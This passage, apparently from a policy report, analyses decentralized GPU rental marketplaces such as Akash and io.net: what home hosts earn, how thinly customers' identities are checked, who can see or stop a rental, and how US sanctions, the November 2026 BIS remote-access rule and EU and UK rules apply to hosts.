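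Reliability varies a lot between services. Dogan says that uptime is less consistent on marketplaces that pool many small hosts, and that a price on Vast.ai may not last five minutes. RunPod sells both dedicated machines and cheaper shared ones without a service-level agreement, which is a promise about uptime. Under Akash Network's *Prop 329* (2026), Overclock Labs' fee for reservations would include 10% of the revenue for the risk of making such promises.

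Javed argues that spreading GPUs across homes in many countries makes the network resilient, since machines in Seoul and Frankfurt keep running if someone attacks a data center in the Middle East. This is true of the network as a whole, but a customer whose host goes down still loses the job unless they have a copy running elsewhere.

Storage is a problem for customers who move between hosts. A 1 TB dataset takes about 2.2 hours to copy at one gigabit per second, and keeping eight H100s idle for that long would cost about $49 at Akash's average price. Customers also have to pay to keep the data somewhere else in case a host disappears.

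Customers also risk exposing their data to the host. In April 2026, Own Your Mind warned that Akash hosts could in theory inspect customers' containers. Confidential computing now reduces this risk, but few hosts offer it. That is a problem for some of Akash's showcase projects, which are designed for medical data. Two winners of a hackathon that Akash co-hosted in February were health agents, one that analyzes photos of wounds and another that checks clinical documents for mistakes. A hospital would need much stronger assurances before sending patient records to a host it doesn't know.

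These costs help explain why cheap GPU rental attracts many small customers. Dogan cites company-card data from Ramp for the first quarter of 2026, in which RunPod had 27.7% of GPU-cloud buyers but only 0.5% of spending. CoreWeave had 35.4% of buyers and 50.8% of spending, so its average customer spent about 80 times as much as RunPod's. RunPod machines start in under a minute, which makes small jobs practical. The data doesn't cover customers who pay in crypto, so it represents RunPod's customers better than Akash's wallet users.

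### What home GPU owners earn

Renting out a gaming PC with a single GPU pays far less than the "something close to minimum wage" that Tom's Hardware describes. Sarı's median price for an RTX 4090 is $0.48 an hour, so it would take about 15 of these cards to earn the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, even before electricity costs.

To estimate what a host keeps after paying for electricity, we assume that a PC with an RTX 4090 uses 0.55 kilowatts when working and 0.08 when idle. We also assume that power costs $0.18 per kilowatt-hour, roughly what US households pay, and that the host receives the full $0.48. A month has about 730 hours.

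| Share of the month rented | Rental income | Electricity | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $350 | $72 | $278 |
| 50% | $175 | $41 | $134 |
| 25% | $88 | $26 | $62 |
| 10% | $35 | $17 | $18 |

At 25% utilization, about Akash's overall rate in early 2026, the owner makes $62 a month. With electricity at $0.35 per kWh, as in some European countries, that falls to $37. Most hosts would earn less than the table shows, because platforms usually take a cut and people renting out home PCs may have to charge less than data centers. The money is a reasonable bonus for someone who already owns the PC, but someone who bought a $2,000 card to rent out would need almost three years to recover the price at $62 a month.

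Owners of weaker cards can lose money. Salad's prices start at $0.015 an hour, according to a price list that Dogan cites. A PC that uses only 100 watts costs $0.018 an hour to run at the same electricity price.

A Render host's earnings depend on the price of RENDER. Under the draft plan, a host who runs jobs on an RTX 4090 for 100 hours a week earns about 17 RENDER, including the reward for being online. The electricity costs about $11, so the host breaks even if RENDER is worth about $0.65. A host with no jobs gets only 2 RENDER a week and needs a price of about $1.21 to cover the cost of leaving the PC on.

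Akash is also recruiting home hosts through Homenode, which opened for sign-ups in early 2026 and accepts the RTX 4090, RTX 5090 and RTX 6000 Ada. Finding enough customers could be difficult. Around the same time, Akash limited its own budget for RTX 5090s to one eight-card machine because there was little demand for them.

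## Who checks the customer's identity?

Most decentralized GPU marketplaces ask customers for little more than an email address and a payment. Akash doesn't require an email address from customers who have a crypto wallet. There is little public evidence that any of these marketplaces routinely checks who owns or controls a customer, although that can determine whether sanctions apply.

### Akash's two routes

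Akash's Console originally served only wallet users. Akash later added card payments because setting up a wallet put off many developers, and in April 2026 it decided to give each group its own website, according to Akash Network's *Console Split*. Console now serves customers who pay by card, and a separate program, Console Air, serves those with a wallet.

A customer who pays by card signs in with an email address or a Google or GitHub account. Akash Network's *Getting Started* describes the card for the free trial as "For identity verification only" and adds that it "prevents abuse". The second explanation is more accurate, because a card is weak evidence of identity but makes it harder for one person to claim many trials. Akash has also made the trial much less attractive to abuse by cutting the credit. Its overview still offers $100, but newer pages offer $1, which buys about 22 minutes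 on an H100 at $2.73 an hour.

A customer with a wallet connects it to Console Air and signs every transaction. According to Akash Network's *Choosing Your Console*, customers can run Console Air themselves, in which case no company keeps a record of their visits. Akash Network describes this route as having "no gatekeeping layer between the user and the chain". The software checks only that the customer controls the wallet and has enough credit in it.

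Card customers accounted for over 85% of spending on Console in April 2026. If wallet customers made up the other 15% across the whole network, they would have spent about $37,500 of the $0.25 million that Akash took in the first quarter. At $1.40 per GPU-hour, the average implied by Messari's figures, that would rent about 12 GPUs for the whole quarter. The real number could be higher, because the 85% figure excludes customers who use the command-line program with their own wallets.

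### What the other networks ask for

On io.net, customers sign in with a Google, Apple or GitHub account or a code sent by email. They then buy credits. Stripe handles card payments and Spherepay handles USDC, according to io.net's *What are IO Credits?*. As of October 2026, io.net's *Overview* of payments lists a 5% fee for paying by card and no fee for paying in crypto. The card fee probably covers processing costs, but it also means customers pay more to use the method that reveals more about them.

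io.net does screen some payments. It uses IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) to estimate the risk of fraud, and staff review first deposits of $1,000 or more. It refuses cards from North Korea, Iran, Syria, Cuba and Russia, but a card's country is no help in screening someone who pays in crypto. Businesses that want monthly invoices must be registered companies and pass a credit check. That is closer to KYC, although a credit check is about whether a company will pay, not who owns it. io.net's *Privacy Policy* from September 2023 also lists names, mailing addresses and phone numbers among the details it "may" collect, which doesn't mean that it asks every customer for them or checks the answers.

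SemiAnalysis reports that Vast.ai accepts cards through Stripe and crypto through Coinbase or Crypto.com. On its home page, *Rent GPUs*, Vast.ai advertises that customers can go from sign-up to a running job in under five minutes, starting at $5. It also markets itself to AI agents that rent GPUs on their own. Even if Vast.ai knew who owned such an account, it might not know who had asked the agent to start a particular job.

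The Render Foundation's FAQ covers how it brings in hosts but not how anyone checks customers' identity or location. That leaves those checks to front ends such as OTOY's. Salad's plan to accept RENDER would let its customers pay without a card.

Aethir's *Connect Wallet and KYC* describes a KYC procedure for hosts rather than customers. Aethir's large customers sign contracts, so the company presumably knows their names, but it may not know who owns them.

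Networks often require more information from hosts than from customers. Akash's program for home hosts asks for a name, an email address and a wallet address, according to Akash Homenode's *Terms of Service* (2026). io.net requires hosts to register at least three wallets if they want rewards for being available. The networks have a commercial reason to ask more of hosts, because they pay hosts and lose money on fake GPUs, while a customer who pays in advance is a much smaller financial risk.

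RunPod's terms of service require customers to declare that they aren't on a US sanctions or export-control list, that nobody on such a list owns or controls them, and that they aren't in an embargoed country. ConductAtlas' *Export Controls and Sanctions Compliance* reproduces the clause as of July 2026.

In the table, a dash means that there is no confirmed information.

| Service | What it collects from customers | What it verifies | Who is barred by country | Who can refuse or end a rental |
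|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akash, through Console | Email or other login; card | The card | – | Overclock Labs; the host |
| Akash, with a wallet | Wallet address | Control of the wallet; its balance | Nobody, as far as the software is concerned | The host |
| io.net | Email or other login; card or wallet | The payment; large first deposits by hand | Cards from North Korea, Iran, Syria, Cuba and Russia | io.net; a host that disconnects |
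| Render | Depends on the front end | – | – | The front end; a host that disconnects |
| Aethir | Contract details from large customers | – | – | Aethir |
| Salad | Company account | – | – | Salad; a PC owner who takes the PC back |
| Vast.ai | Account; card or crypto payment | The payment | – | Vast.ai; a host that disconnects |
| RunPod | Account; declaration about sanctions | – | Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria, three occupied regions of Ukraine, Venezuela's government | RunPod |

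### Promises and checks

RunPod's clause is a promise by the customer. It gives RunPod grounds to close an account, and it may deter a company with a reputation to protect. But it doesn't stop someone who is willing to lie, and the clause itself doesn't require customers to send proof of ownership.

Akash Homenode's terms bar hosts who are on the Treasury's sanctions list or act for someone who is, but unlike RunPod's clause, they don't mention companies that such a person owns. Neither RunPod nor Homenode names China. A Chinese software company that isn't on any list could truthfully agree to RunPod's clause, but US law might still bar it from renting a particular chip.

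Some ordinary cloud providers are stricter. The Indian company E2E Networks bars users from 46 countries and regions, according to its *Restricted D5 Countries*. The name refers to Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China and Russia. E2E's list is longer than the US one and includes countries that the embargo doesn't cover, such as Vietnam.

Identity checks differ in what they can reveal. Suppose a company registered in Singapore wants to rent eight H100s, and a sanctioned person owns 60% of it through a holding company in another country. US sanctions then bar Americans from doing business with the Singapore company too.

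| Check | What the marketplace learns | Does it reveal the sanctioned owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Promise in a contract | The company says it isn't sanctioned | Only if the company is honest |
| IP address | The connection appears to come from Singapore | No |
| Card payment | A bank issued a card to the company or an employee | No |
| Wallet screening | The wallet isn't on a sanctions list | No |
| Identity document | The employee who opened the account is a real person | No |
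| Company registry | The company exists, and a holding company owns most of it | No, but it shows where to look next |
| Ownership check | Who is behind the holding company | Yes, if the documents are genuine |

This customer would pass most of these checks even if everyone did them correctly. A card payment is good evidence that the seller will get its money. The bank may well know who owns the company, but it doesn't tell the marketplace.

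The simpler checks are still useful. An IP check can block someone who connects openly from an embargoed country, and a card payment leaves a record that investigators can follow later. Even a full ownership check only describes the customer on the day of the check. The company could later change owners or let somebody else use the GPUs.

### Who can see what?

The table shows what each party involved in a rental would normally be able to see.

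| Party | About the customer | About the rental | About the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front end | Email, IP address and any wallet it manages | Hardware, host, price and duration | The instructions for starting it |
| Card processor | Name and billing details | Amount and date of the payment | Nothing |
| Crypto exchange | Usually a verified identity | Tokens bought and the wallet they went to | Nothing |
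| Stablecoin issuer | A name only if the customer deals with it directly | Transfers between wallets | Nothing |
| Public ledger (Akash) | Wallet address | Hardware, host, price and duration | A hash of the instructions |
| Host | Wallet address on Akash; IP addresses that connect to the machine | Hardware, price and duration | Nearly everything, unless the customer encrypts it |

No party in the table has all the information about a customer. When a customer pays by card on Akash, Stripe has the name on the card, Console has the account that rented the machine, and the host can see the program. An investigator could combine this information by making three requests, possibly to companies in three countries.

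A front end that sells inference receives the customer's prompts, so it sees more than a company that rents out whole machines, which has no prompts to review. AkashChat's *Terms of Service* allow the company to review content and suspend accounts, and prohibit uses such as writing malicious code.

Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, can freeze the coins in a particular wallet. This can stop a customer from paying for another rental but doesn't end a job the customer has already paid for. Circle's power is more relevant to io.net, which still takes USDC, than to Akash, where leases now run on ACT. The Render Foundation has similar freeze authority over RENDER.

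### What the public ledger reveals

Investigators can try to identify the owner of a wallet on Akash's ledger by tracing where its tokens came from. Akash Network's guide for wallet users suggests buying AKT on exchanges such as Kraken and Coinbase, which check their customers' identity. If the AKT in a wallet came straight from one of these exchanges, the exchange can tell investigators whose account it left. This evidence gets weaker each time the tokens change hands, because the buyer may no longer be the one using them.

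The Treasury's sanctions list also includes some crypto addresses, so anyone can check whether a wallet on the Akash ledger is on it. A match would be strong evidence, but finding none means very little, since a new wallet takes minutes to create and the list covers only addresses that investigators have already found.

The ledger can also expose honest customers. If a startup pays from a wallet that people know belongs to it, competitors can see how many GPUs it rents and when it started renting more. The startup can't remove those records later. Ordinary company records are less permanent. According to Akash Network's *Privacy Policy*, the Cayman Islands foundation that operates Akash's website keeps personal data indefinitely but deletes it if the person asks. The foundation is separate from Overclock Labs, so a deletion request to one wouldn't necessarily reach the other's records.

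### What confidential computing hides

Confidential computing takes away most of the host's view of the job, including the customer's files, model and prompts.

An Akash host can probably still see the name of the public container a job starts from, how long the job runs, how much data moves in and out, and how much power the GPUs use. As Li and colleagues noted, power readings can distinguish training from inference, but they don't show whether someone is training a medical model or a weapon-guidance system.

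For a customer who pays through Console, confidential computing mainly protects data from the host, since Console and Stripe still have records that could identify the customer. The large clouds sell it on similar terms. If a wallet customer uses it, the marketplace doesn't have the customer's name, and nobody but the customer can see inside the job. Only the ledger and perhaps a crypto exchange could then link the hardware to a person.

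It is unclear how much monitoring confidential computing removes in practice, but probably little, because most hosts have no reason to read their customers' files and customers would object if they did. It does mean that a host who becomes suspicious, or receives a court order, has much less to hand over.

### Who can stop a rental?

A host on Akash Network can end a lease at any time, so the claim in the network's overview that "No single entity can shut down your application" is not quite right. The claim makes more sense for the network as a whole, because a wallet customer who loses a lease can rent from another host and has no account that a company could close.

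This protection depends on how many hosts have the right hardware. The overview claims hosts in more than 85 countries, which is hard to reconcile with Messari's average of 58 hosts in early 2026. Probably few of those 58 had eight H100s free on a given day. Customers can easily switch hosts if they need a small server, but may have only two or three to choose from if they need a large machine.

Hosts have the clearest power to refuse sanctioned customers, but almost no information on which to base the decision. A host on Akash can decide not to bid, but at that point it knows only a wallet customer's address and hardware request. It could screen the address against the Treasury's sanctions list, or accept only wallets it already knows, which would lose it business.

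Company-run services such as Salad and RunPod can close a customer's account, and a customer whose account is closed by mistake has no alternative within that service.

### The case for access without identity checks

Akash Network treats the wallet route as a matter of principle, arguing in *Console Split* that dropping it would look like a retreat from the network's permissionless roots. Supporters of open access make several more specific arguments, some better than others.

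Akash Network's *Billing & Credits* recommended wallets to customers who want the most control and privacy. Customers have good reason to avoid giving every cloud company a copy of their passport. In 2025, the crypto exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support staff to copy data on about 69,000 customers, including images of identity documents. A network that never collects these documents avoids the risk of leaking them. But a wallet on a public ledger hides the customer's name while making their spending visible to everyone, so paying by card may be more private for a company worried about competitors.

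**People without cards or documents.** The World Bank estimates that about 1.3 billion adults had no bank or mobile-money account in 2024. Few of them are likely to want to rent an H100, but crypto can also help students and programmers whose cards don't work on foreign websites. It helps people without identity documents much less, because the large exchanges where Akash sends new customers also ask for documents. Access is therefore a better reason to accept crypto than to skip identity checks, since a front end could take crypto and still ask who the customer is.

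io.net says its clusters are ready in under 90 seconds, while large clouds may ask for detailed KYC information and take two weeks. Delays like that matter to someone who needs a GPU for an afternoon. But the comparison also includes waiting lists and long contracts, so it doesn't show how much of the delay comes from KYC. Vast.ai's five-minute sign-up suggests that opening an account and taking a payment adds very little delay. A full ownership check would take longer, particularly for a company with several layers of owners.

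Arbitrary exclusion is probably the best argument, because companies do exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Akash Homenode's terms bar citizens of Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria wherever they live, so an Iranian engineer who has spent 20 years in Canada can't offer a gaming PC. The terms also let Homenode close an account "for any or no reason". In 2019, GitHub, a website where programmers share code, restricted accounts in Iran because of US sanctions, including those of developers with no connection to the Iranian government. It restored full service about a year and a half later, in January 2021, after getting a license from the US government.

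An open network excludes no one, so it avoids this kind of mistake but also can't turn away a weapons developer or a sanctioned bank. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many users of each kind take the wallet route, what they could do with the GPUs, and whether they have other options. Akash knows how much wallet users spend, but the route's design prevents it from identifying most of them, so neither Akash nor its critics can show whether they are mainly students and privacy-minded developers.

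Card users account for most of the spending on Akash's Console, which suggests that most Akash customers accept some loss of anonymity for convenience. This weakens the claim that a GPU marketplace needs anonymous access to attract business. We can infer less from it about people who can only pay from a wallet, because a small share of spending could still come from many customers with small budgets.

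## What does the law require of the networks and their hosts?

No US law in force requires everyone who rents out GPUs to identify their customers, so thin identity checks aren't illegal in themselves. But sanctions and export controls forbid particular rentals. Export controls hardly applied to rented computing until a rule on remote access to AI chips took effect on November 19, 2026. Much of that rule fits a single large data center better than many separate hosts.

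### Before 2026, renting was not exporting

In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued an advisory opinion on networked computing, which concluded that supplying computing capacity was a service outside its regulations. It took the same position in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a guide to the new rule from the law firm Wiley, explains that data centers could therefore give remote access to customers in places where shipping the same hardware would have required a license. For example, a company in Shenzhen that couldn't buy an H100 could rent one in Malaysia.

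In May 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that suppliers might need a license if they knew a Chinese customer would use the chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. But marketplace hosts rarely know what a customer will use the chips for.

BIS also restricted who could own the chips. Its May guidance (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) said exporters need a license for advanced chips meant for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore couldn't freely buy H100s and list them on a marketplace. The guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centers keep using the chips they had, but Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, points out that it doesn't define the phrase. That leaves some doubt about whether it covers a host who bought second-hand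 chips without asking where they came from.

### Two attempts to require identity checks

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US providers of infrastructure as a service to identify their foreign customers. Providers would have collected names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and checked who ultimately owned each foreign customer. They would also have had to make their foreign resellers do the same, and report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

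RunPod and Salad would clearly have been providers under this proposal. An American who rents out a gaming PC through Akash would probably have been one too, because the customer can run any software on it. The proposal let providers adapt their checks to their size, but it had no obvious exemption for someone with a single GPU. That person would have had to find out the name of an anonymous customer who used Akash's wallet route.

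The comment period closed in April 2024, and Commerce doesn't appear to have issued a final rule. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the AI reporting requirement in January 2025. The identity checks are based on a January 2021 order, so Commerce could probably still finalize that part.

A narrower duty came into force in January 2026 as a condition of some licenses to sell AI chips to China. The company that receives the chips must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026). Applicants must also provide information about remote users. Other conditions cap shipments to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to US customers and require a laboratory to test the chips. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the laboratory can test a sample instead of every chip.

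This rule affects a marketplace only if one of its hosts has chips sold under such a license. A Chinese company that listed those chips for anonymous rental would have trouble keeping its promise to screen remote users. The rule doesn't require anything of a host in Germany who bought an ordinary H100.

### The November 2026 rule, step by step

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. BIS used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip that stage (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Comments are open until January 19, 2027, and BIS could revise the rule afterwards. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, following an executive order.

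The part about remote access is section 744.24 of the export regulations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives a detailed account of it. A license is necessary when all of the following are true:

1. The items are advanced AI chips, or servers, software or technology related to them.
2. Someone exports them from the US, sends them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country.
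3. That person has "knowledge" that the chips will be used in a data center that gives certain companies access to computing power.
4. Those companies have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Country Group D:5 or Macau.
5. The computing power they get exceeds 12,000,000 TPP.

Suppose a data center in Poland wants to buy 1,000 H100s and rent them to a Chinese software company. The exporter now needs a license if it knows about the plan, and BIS will decide applications case by case. Suppose instead that the data center already has the chips and rents them to a French company. If it later switches to the Chinese customer, the change of use counts as a transfer even though the chips don't move, and the data center needs a license.

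The rule depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, not where the customer logs in. A Singapore company whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen falls under the rule, but the Shanghai office of an American company doesn't, at least under this test. Data centers must also investigate direct and indirect ownership or control. That seems to include minority stakes, but it isn't clear what a data center should do if it finds that a Chinese investor owns, say, 30% of a customer's shares.

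BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses what an online shop or social media app shows its users. A Chinese shopping site could therefore rent many GPUs abroad to recommend products. On a marketplace, a host would mostly have to take the customer's word that the GPUs are being used for this purpose, especially if confidential computing hides the job.

Export rules normally exempt foreign products that contain small amounts of American content, but this one doesn't, so a server made in Taiwan with an H100 inside is still covered.

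Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license, or they "face future export restrictions". This sounds more like a threat to cut off new chips than a fine for past rentals, but Morrison Foerster warns that the rule contains "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments. Operators could reply that BIS had said in its own advisory opinions that such rentals weren't exports.

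The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, according to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). This may make it harder to predict how BIS will interpret the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write.

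### Hosts in five more countries

Another part of the rule could affect small hosts sooner. Sellers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the seller files reports.

This license requirement doesn't depend on the 12 million threshold. If a Brazilian wants to add one H100 to a machine on Akash, the seller may need a license, whoever the eventual customers are. License exceptions may still apply to some gaming cards.

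If every new customer renting a GPU already in Brazil counted as a new user of the chip, every lease there could require a license. BIS probably doesn't intend this, since Wiley reads the rule as only narrowing the old position on remote access.

Singapore's government is consulting affected companies and has said it doesn't condone using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026).

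### How many GPUs is 12 million TPP?

Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's peak speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced it as

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. Many chips do twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long, so TPP is often the same at 8 and 16 bits. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. Nvidia often advertises twice that speed by assuming "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation, but TPP excludes this gain.

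The aggregate is the sum over all the chips. BIS used the same method for license applications before the new rule, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade regulations. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds.

| GPU | TPP per chip | GPUs that make 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | 36,000 | About 333 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | About 758 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | About 2,270 |
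| A100 | 4,992 | About 2,400 |

The rule doesn't cover many weaker gaming cards. Under the existing definitions, a chip not designed or marketed for data centers is covered only if its TPP is at least 4,800. The RTX 4090 is just above that threshold, while the RTX 4080 is below it, at about 3,100. A large part of Salad's network is therefore probably outside the rule.

TPP measures capacity regardless of how long a customer uses it, so a Chinese company could rent 750 H100s for a year and stay under the threshold, though renting 800 for an afternoon would exceed it. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model took about 2.79 million GPU-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. 750 GPUs would supply that many hours in about five months. The threshold therefore prevents the largest projects from running at a single site but still allows substantial training runs.

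Everything on Akash also fits under the threshold. One tracker lists 587 GPUs for late 2025, which would total 9.3 million TPP, or 77% of the threshold, even if they were all H100s. The network probably had about 785 GPUs at the time, which would exceed the threshold only if nearly all of them were H100s or better, and they weren't. The 808 GPUs that Akash hired under its second incentive program, which included A100s and RTX 4090s, total about 10 million TPP. The network has also shrunk since then.

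Those totals also assume that companies from Country Group D:5 rented every GPU, because the rule doesn't count computing power that goes to anyone else. It is less clear whether the threshold applies to each such company separately or to all of them together. EconoTimes describes computing power supplied to "a company", while Morrison Foerster uses the plural. If the threshold applies to all of them together, a data center that rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese customers would need a license.

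### Is a network one linked data center?

Whether a larger network exceeds the threshold depends largely on whether the rule treats its many hosts as one facility. If io.net's roughly 12,000 real GPUs in April 2024 had all been RTX 4090s, their total would have been about 63 million TPP, more than five times the threshold.

The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Ordinary Akash hosts don't fit this description well. They use the same auction, but each runs its own machines, and nothing moves a customer's work between hosts or keeps copies of it elsewhere. A customer who rents from ten hosts could use their own software to connect them, possibly without the hosts knowing.

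io.net is a closer fit, because it joins machines from different hosts into a cluster and spreads the work among them. Salad also restarts jobs on other PCs when one drops out. Whether either "replicates data as a unified whole" is debatable. BIS probably had in mind a cloud company with several large sites, but a regulator worried about evasion could read the words more broadly.

AkashML may fit the rule best. To serve a popular model from several hosts, it needs a copy of the model on each and a way to divide requests among them, which looks like sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Its customers through OpenRouter might also count, since the rule covers "indirect" access. But AkashML is still too small for this to matter. Even the high estimate of 305 GPUs for August 2026 would come to 4.8 million TPP if they were all H100s.

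It is also unclear whether a gaming PC in a bedroom counts as a "data center". In ordinary English it doesn't, but if BIS excluded every home PC, a company could avoid the rule by spreading 3,000 RTX 4090s across 3,000 homes. BIS may see little reason to deal with this case, because slow home connections would make those GPUs a poor substitute for a real data center.

### Who makes the transfer?

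When a foreign data center starts serving customers above the threshold, the rule makes "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" responsible for the license. In an ordinary data center, one company often fills all of these roles. On Akash, the host owns the machine, runs it and can end the lease, so the host is the party most likely to be responsible. Most hosts use software that bids automatically, but this is unlikely to excuse them, because they chose to run it.

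A host with eight H100s has about 127,000 TPP, or 1% of the threshold. It would take 95 such hosts to exceed the threshold. If BIS did treat them as linked, each would be responsible for a total it doesn't control. An Akash host could look up the other hosts' leases on the public ledger, but the ledger doesn't show where the wallets' owners are headquartered.

Whoever runs a front end that only takes payments has a good argument that they don't transfer any chips. io.net's argument is weaker because it assigns machines to customers, which makes it look more like an operator. Akash's programmers and token holders neither possess the chips nor assign them, so they are the least likely to need a license.

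### Can a host know an anonymous customer?

BIS's definition of "knowledge" covers both actual knowledge and awareness of a "high probability" that something is true. BIS can infer that awareness from someone's willful avoidance of the facts, so refusing to read a warning email doesn't by itself protect a host.

When an Akash host bids on a job, it may have only the customer's wallet address, which isn't evidence of a Chinese headquarters. Once the job is running, the host would find it harder to plead ignorance if it saw a Beijing company's name throughout the customer's files and steady connections from that company's network. Even then, it would need to know that the total exceeded 12 million TPP, which a host with eight GPUs would have little reason to suspect.

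It is unclear whether offering anonymous rentals is itself a way of avoiding the facts. BIS's general guidance has long told exporters that, without warning signs, they don't have to check what customers tell them. But the new rule's summary says that data centers must perform "robust due diligence" on customers, so a company that rents 1,000 H100s to customers it knows only by their wallets, without asking any questions, would be taking a serious legal risk. A small host could argue that the duty applies only to data centers that might reach the threshold. The rule's stated focus on "significant" computing power supports that argument, but BIS hasn't confirmed it.

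### GPUs inside the United States

The rule is inconsistent about where the data centers must be. Its summary refers to "overseas data centers", but its background section uses the phrase "wherever located". Stan reads the rule as covering data centers anywhere. Johnson mistakenly describes the affected data centers as being in arms-embargoed countries, when the rule depends on where the customers are headquartered.

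The rule probably doesn't cover GPUs that are already in the United States. It applies when somebody exports a chip, sends it between foreign countries or transfers it within a country, and BIS's regulations define an in-country transfer as a change within the same foreign country. If Nvidia sells a chip to a data center in Texas and the chip stays there, none of these has happened. In its announcement, BIS also said the rule was meant to prevent evasion through data centers "in third countries".

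A data center in Poland needs a license to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, but a data center in Texas probably doesn't, even though the customer gets the same computing power. One possible defense of this difference is that US authorities can more easily investigate a data center in Texas. But without a rule requiring data centers to identify their customers, the authorities might not know they had a reason to investigate.

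Congress could close this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power to regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items, so that it wouldn't have to work through the movement or use of the chip. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate doesn't appear to have voted on it. The Cloud Security Act, another bill on the subject, doesn't appear to have become law either. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

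### Sanctions apply to a single GPU

Sanctions are a more immediate risk for American hosts and companies, because they apply regardless of size and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control can impose civil penalties on Americans who unknowingly deal with a sanctioned party. In 2025, the maximum civil penalty under most sanctions programs was $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Criminal cases require proof that the person acted willfully.

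The office has already penalized crypto companies over small payments. In December 2020, BitGo, a California crypto wallet company, agreed to pay $98,830 over 183 transactions, worth about $9,000 in total, by users in places such as Iran, Cuba and Crimea. BitGo had let people open accounts with a name and an email address, but it also had their IP addresses, which showed where they were.

BitPay, which processes crypto payments for shops, agreed to pay $507,375 two months later. It had screened the shops but not their customers, although it had information about where the customers were. A company that sells inference through a reseller and screens only the reseller is in a similar position.

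In both cases, the Treasury emphasized information that the companies had and didn't use. Many marketplaces are in the same position, since front ends and hosts usually have access to IP addresses. Blocking connections from embargoed countries is cheap and would probably count in a company's favor, but it wouldn't remove the risk, because customers can hide their location.

The Treasury also considers the size of the business, the harm done and the quality of its checks. It is therefore unlikely to pursue a hobbyist in Ohio who unknowingly earned $5 from someone in Tehran, though it could. Overclock Labs, RunPod and Salad are more plausible targets because they are American companies with many customers. A German host isn't bound by most US sanctions in the same way, but it can be liable if it causes an American company to break them.

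The law is less clear about who, if anyone, is responsible for the software itself. In November 2024, a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury couldn't block certain programs belonging to Tornado Cash, a service that hides where crypto came from, because nobody could own or change them. Akash would have trouble relying on that ruling, since its token holders regularly vote to change its software.

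The table compares how the two sets of rules would treat four rentals. The Chinese company isn't on any sanctions list, isn't working on weapons and doesn't qualify for the recommender exception. All the hosts are American citizens.

| Rental | November 2026 rule | US sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| One RTX 4090 in Ohio, to a person on the blocking list | No license needed | Forbidden |
| Eight H100s in Poland, to the Chinese company | No license needed, unless the host is part of a much larger linked data center | Allowed |
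| 1,000 H100s in Poland, to the Chinese company | License needed if the host has "knowledge" | Allowed |
| 1,000 H100s in Texas, to the Chinese company | Probably no license needed | Allowed |

Most rentals on decentralized marketplaces are closer in size to those in the first two rows, so for their hosts, checking whether a customer is sanctioned matters more than adding up TPP.

### Europe and the UK

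The European Union has a comparable ban for Russia. Its 19th sanctions package, adopted in October 2025, prohibits EU suppliers from providing AI and high-performance computing services to Russia's government and to organizations established in Russia. The ban has no equivalent of the 12 million threshold, so a host in Berlin who rents a few H100s to a Moscow company could break it. But EU law doesn't hold people liable if they didn't know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking the sanctions, so anonymous rentals are less risky for a host in Berlin than for one in the United States.

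The UK is closer to the American approach. Since June 2022, its Treasury has been able to fine people for breaking financial sanctions without showing that they knew or suspected it.

Neither the EU nor the UK appears to have a rule like section 744.24 for Chinese companies, or a general duty to identify people who rent GPUs. The US rule can still apply to hosts there because it covers American chip technology abroad. A data center in Manchester with 1,000 H100s may need permission from the US government to serve a customer it could serve freely under British law.

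## Do sanctioned or export-restricted actors gain unmonitored compute?

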